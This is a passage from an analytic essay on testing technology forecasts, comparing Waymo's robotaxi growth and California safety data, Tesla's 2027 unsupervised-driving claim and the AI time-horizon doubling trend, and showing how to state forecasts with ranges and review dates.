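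The plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 has a similar problem. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo intends to pay for part of the expansion with $5 billion it borrowed in October. Growing from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 takes 2.3 doublings, or one every six months. Stumpf gives an intermediate goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch, official filings listed 3,871 cars in June and 4,488 in November, a rise of 16% in five months. Money can speed that up, but more cars will produce more rides only if people are waiting for them. New cities also need places to charge and repair the cars, which Axios named as a possible limit on growth when Waymo served ten cities.

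Revenue is a second, cruder measure. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) reports that revenue at Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, rose by 8% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is consistent with a slowdown, but a fall in revenue at another business in the division could have offset growth at Waymo.

All of this concerns deployment. Rides depend on permits, prices, weather and the number of chargers, so they can fall while the driving improves. During the weak third quarter, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, down from 291, although its cars drove further. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. Stops that needed remote help stayed flat at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Someone who judged the technology by rides would have concluded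 that it got worse that summer, although neither of these measures worsened.

### Two harder claims

Musk's claim that Tesla's unsupervised software will work everywhere in 2027 and the claim that AI time horizons will keep doubling are both about capability, but the tests give quite different results for them.

| Test | Tesla's software works everywhere in 2027 | AI time horizons keep doubling |
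|---|---|---|
| Axis | No chart; Tesla publishes no failure rates for its versions | Length of self-contained software tasks at 50% success |
| Input | Driving data and computing; nobody outside Tesla knows how much more it needs | Computing for training, which grows four- to fivefold a year |
| Doublings needed and observed | Impossible to count | About 4 to reach a working month, against about 14 since 2019 |
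| Ceiling | Possibly an error floor, at an unknown height | None in the unit, but METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours |
| Performance needed | Near-perfect | Average if a person checks the work, near-perfect if nobody does |
| Independent measures | Few; the main safety figures are Tesla's own | Other test suites agree, but company data on real work show slower growth |
| Result that would refute it | A date, weakened by the proviso about regulators | A year of new models below the trend, if the tests can measure them |

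The third test separates the claims most clearly. A forecast that AI models will complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate requires four more doublings, less than a third of the number already in its seven-year record. A record that long makes four more doublings a reasonable default, though not a guarantee. Musk's claim has no comparable record. Tesla's registrations in Texas have doubled more than five times, but they started from 42 cars and measure deployment.

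Reliability is the larger problem for Tesla. A car that drives unsupervised in Mumbai, in snow and through roadworks needs a very low failure rate in all of those conditions, and eight cities in two warm states are weak evidence for that. The reliability test matters little for the narrow claim about time horizons, because a programmer can discard a bad answer. It matters a great deal if someone uses that claim to predict that AI will replace the programmer. The time-horizon trend then also fails the first test, because a chart of tidy software tasks at 50% success is a poor measure of the ability to do a job.

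Musk gave a year, which many forecasters do not, and told shareholders he would be "shocked" if the software did not work by then, dpa reports. But he did not specify a result in either statement. He could easily name one, such as a maximum number of crashes per million unsupervised miles in every American state that permits driverless cars, counted by the federal safety agency. If Tesla met that target by the end of 2027, most sceptics would have to concede, and if it did not, he could no longer blame regulators.

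Some failures matter more than others, so the tests shouldn't be added up into a score. One failure can be enough to reject a claim, as when the quantity on the chart has nothing to do with the promise, while a claim that fails on independent evidence may only need more time. Sceptics' predictions need the same tests. A sceptic who says that time horizons will flatten in 2027 should be able to say which input will run out, or where the ceiling is and how anyone knows, rather than only that every curve flattens.

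### How to state a forecast

A responsible forecast specifies the quantity, who will measure it and when, and a range with a probability. FutureSearch offers a usable example, though its text seems to be machine-written and its facts need checking. It forecasts the weekly number of paid rides that Waymo or Alphabet will report at the time of Alphabet's next results, in late January or early February 2027. Its median is 650,000, with a 10% chance of a number below 510,000 and a 10% chance of one above 880,000. FutureSearch acknowledges that the question has a weakness, because the company may repeat "over half a million" whatever the true number is.

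California's figures are better to use because the company has to file them even when they are unflattering. The data from the past three years don't show which curve is right, so we should extend them with several. The table does this for rides per week, starting from 357,000 in September 2026.

| Curve | December 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, at the average pace since September 2024 | 430,000 | 740,000 | 1,540,000 |
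| Exponential, at the pace since September 2025 | 395,000 | 535,000 | 805,000 |
| Straight line, adding as many rides as in the past year | 385,000 | 475,000 | 595,000 |
| Logistic, through the three Septembers | 370,000 | 390,000 | 400,000 |

The highest curve is only 16% above the lowest three months out, so the choice of curve hardly matters, but two years out it is almost four times as high. A forecaster who shows only one curve, even a carefully fitted one, hides most of the uncertainty about 2028.

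None of the curves accounts for the freeway ban. After the May pause, rides fell by about 12%, from 329,000 a week in May to 288,000 in July and August. A similar fall from September's level would bring weekly rides to about 315,000, which is lower than any curve in the table. Growth in the new counties may offset some of that by December. A longer forecast period leaves more time for the service to spread, but also for an accident like the one that ended Cruise.

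A forecast that takes account of this could give an 80% probability that Waymo will provide between 300,000 and 400,000 rides a week in California in December 2026, with a median of 350,000. The 80% range could then be 330,000 to 750,000 for September 2027, with a median of 480,000, and 300,000 to 1.4 million for September 2028, with a median of 600,000. These ranges rest partly on judgment, and another forecaster could defend different ones. The top of the range rises quickly because an expanding service can double, while the bottom hardly moves because a regulator can stop the service at any time.

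The forecast also needs a review date. The third-quarter figures were out by 25 November, so the fourth-quarter figures should appear around the end of February 2027. Hubbard set a good example earlier in 2026. When rides fell in May and June, he suggested that the freeway pause was responsible and named two things to look for in the next release: a rebound in rides and a recovery in average trip length. Rides did rebound, and the average trip with a passenger rose from 3.93 miles to 4.25.

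A forecaster can test for a ceiling in the same way. Suppose Waymo regains access to the freeways and opens service across the eighteen counties. If rides then stay below 357,000 a week for two full quarters, demand is probably close to its limit at current prices, and the forecaster should lower the later ranges. If rides pass 430,000 a week in the first of those quarters, permits and pauses were the main cause of the 2026 slowdown, and the forecaster should give the upper curves more weight. If the ban is still in force in the summer of 2027, the forecaster won't be able to tell from the figures which explanation is correct, and should set a new date without claiming to have been right.
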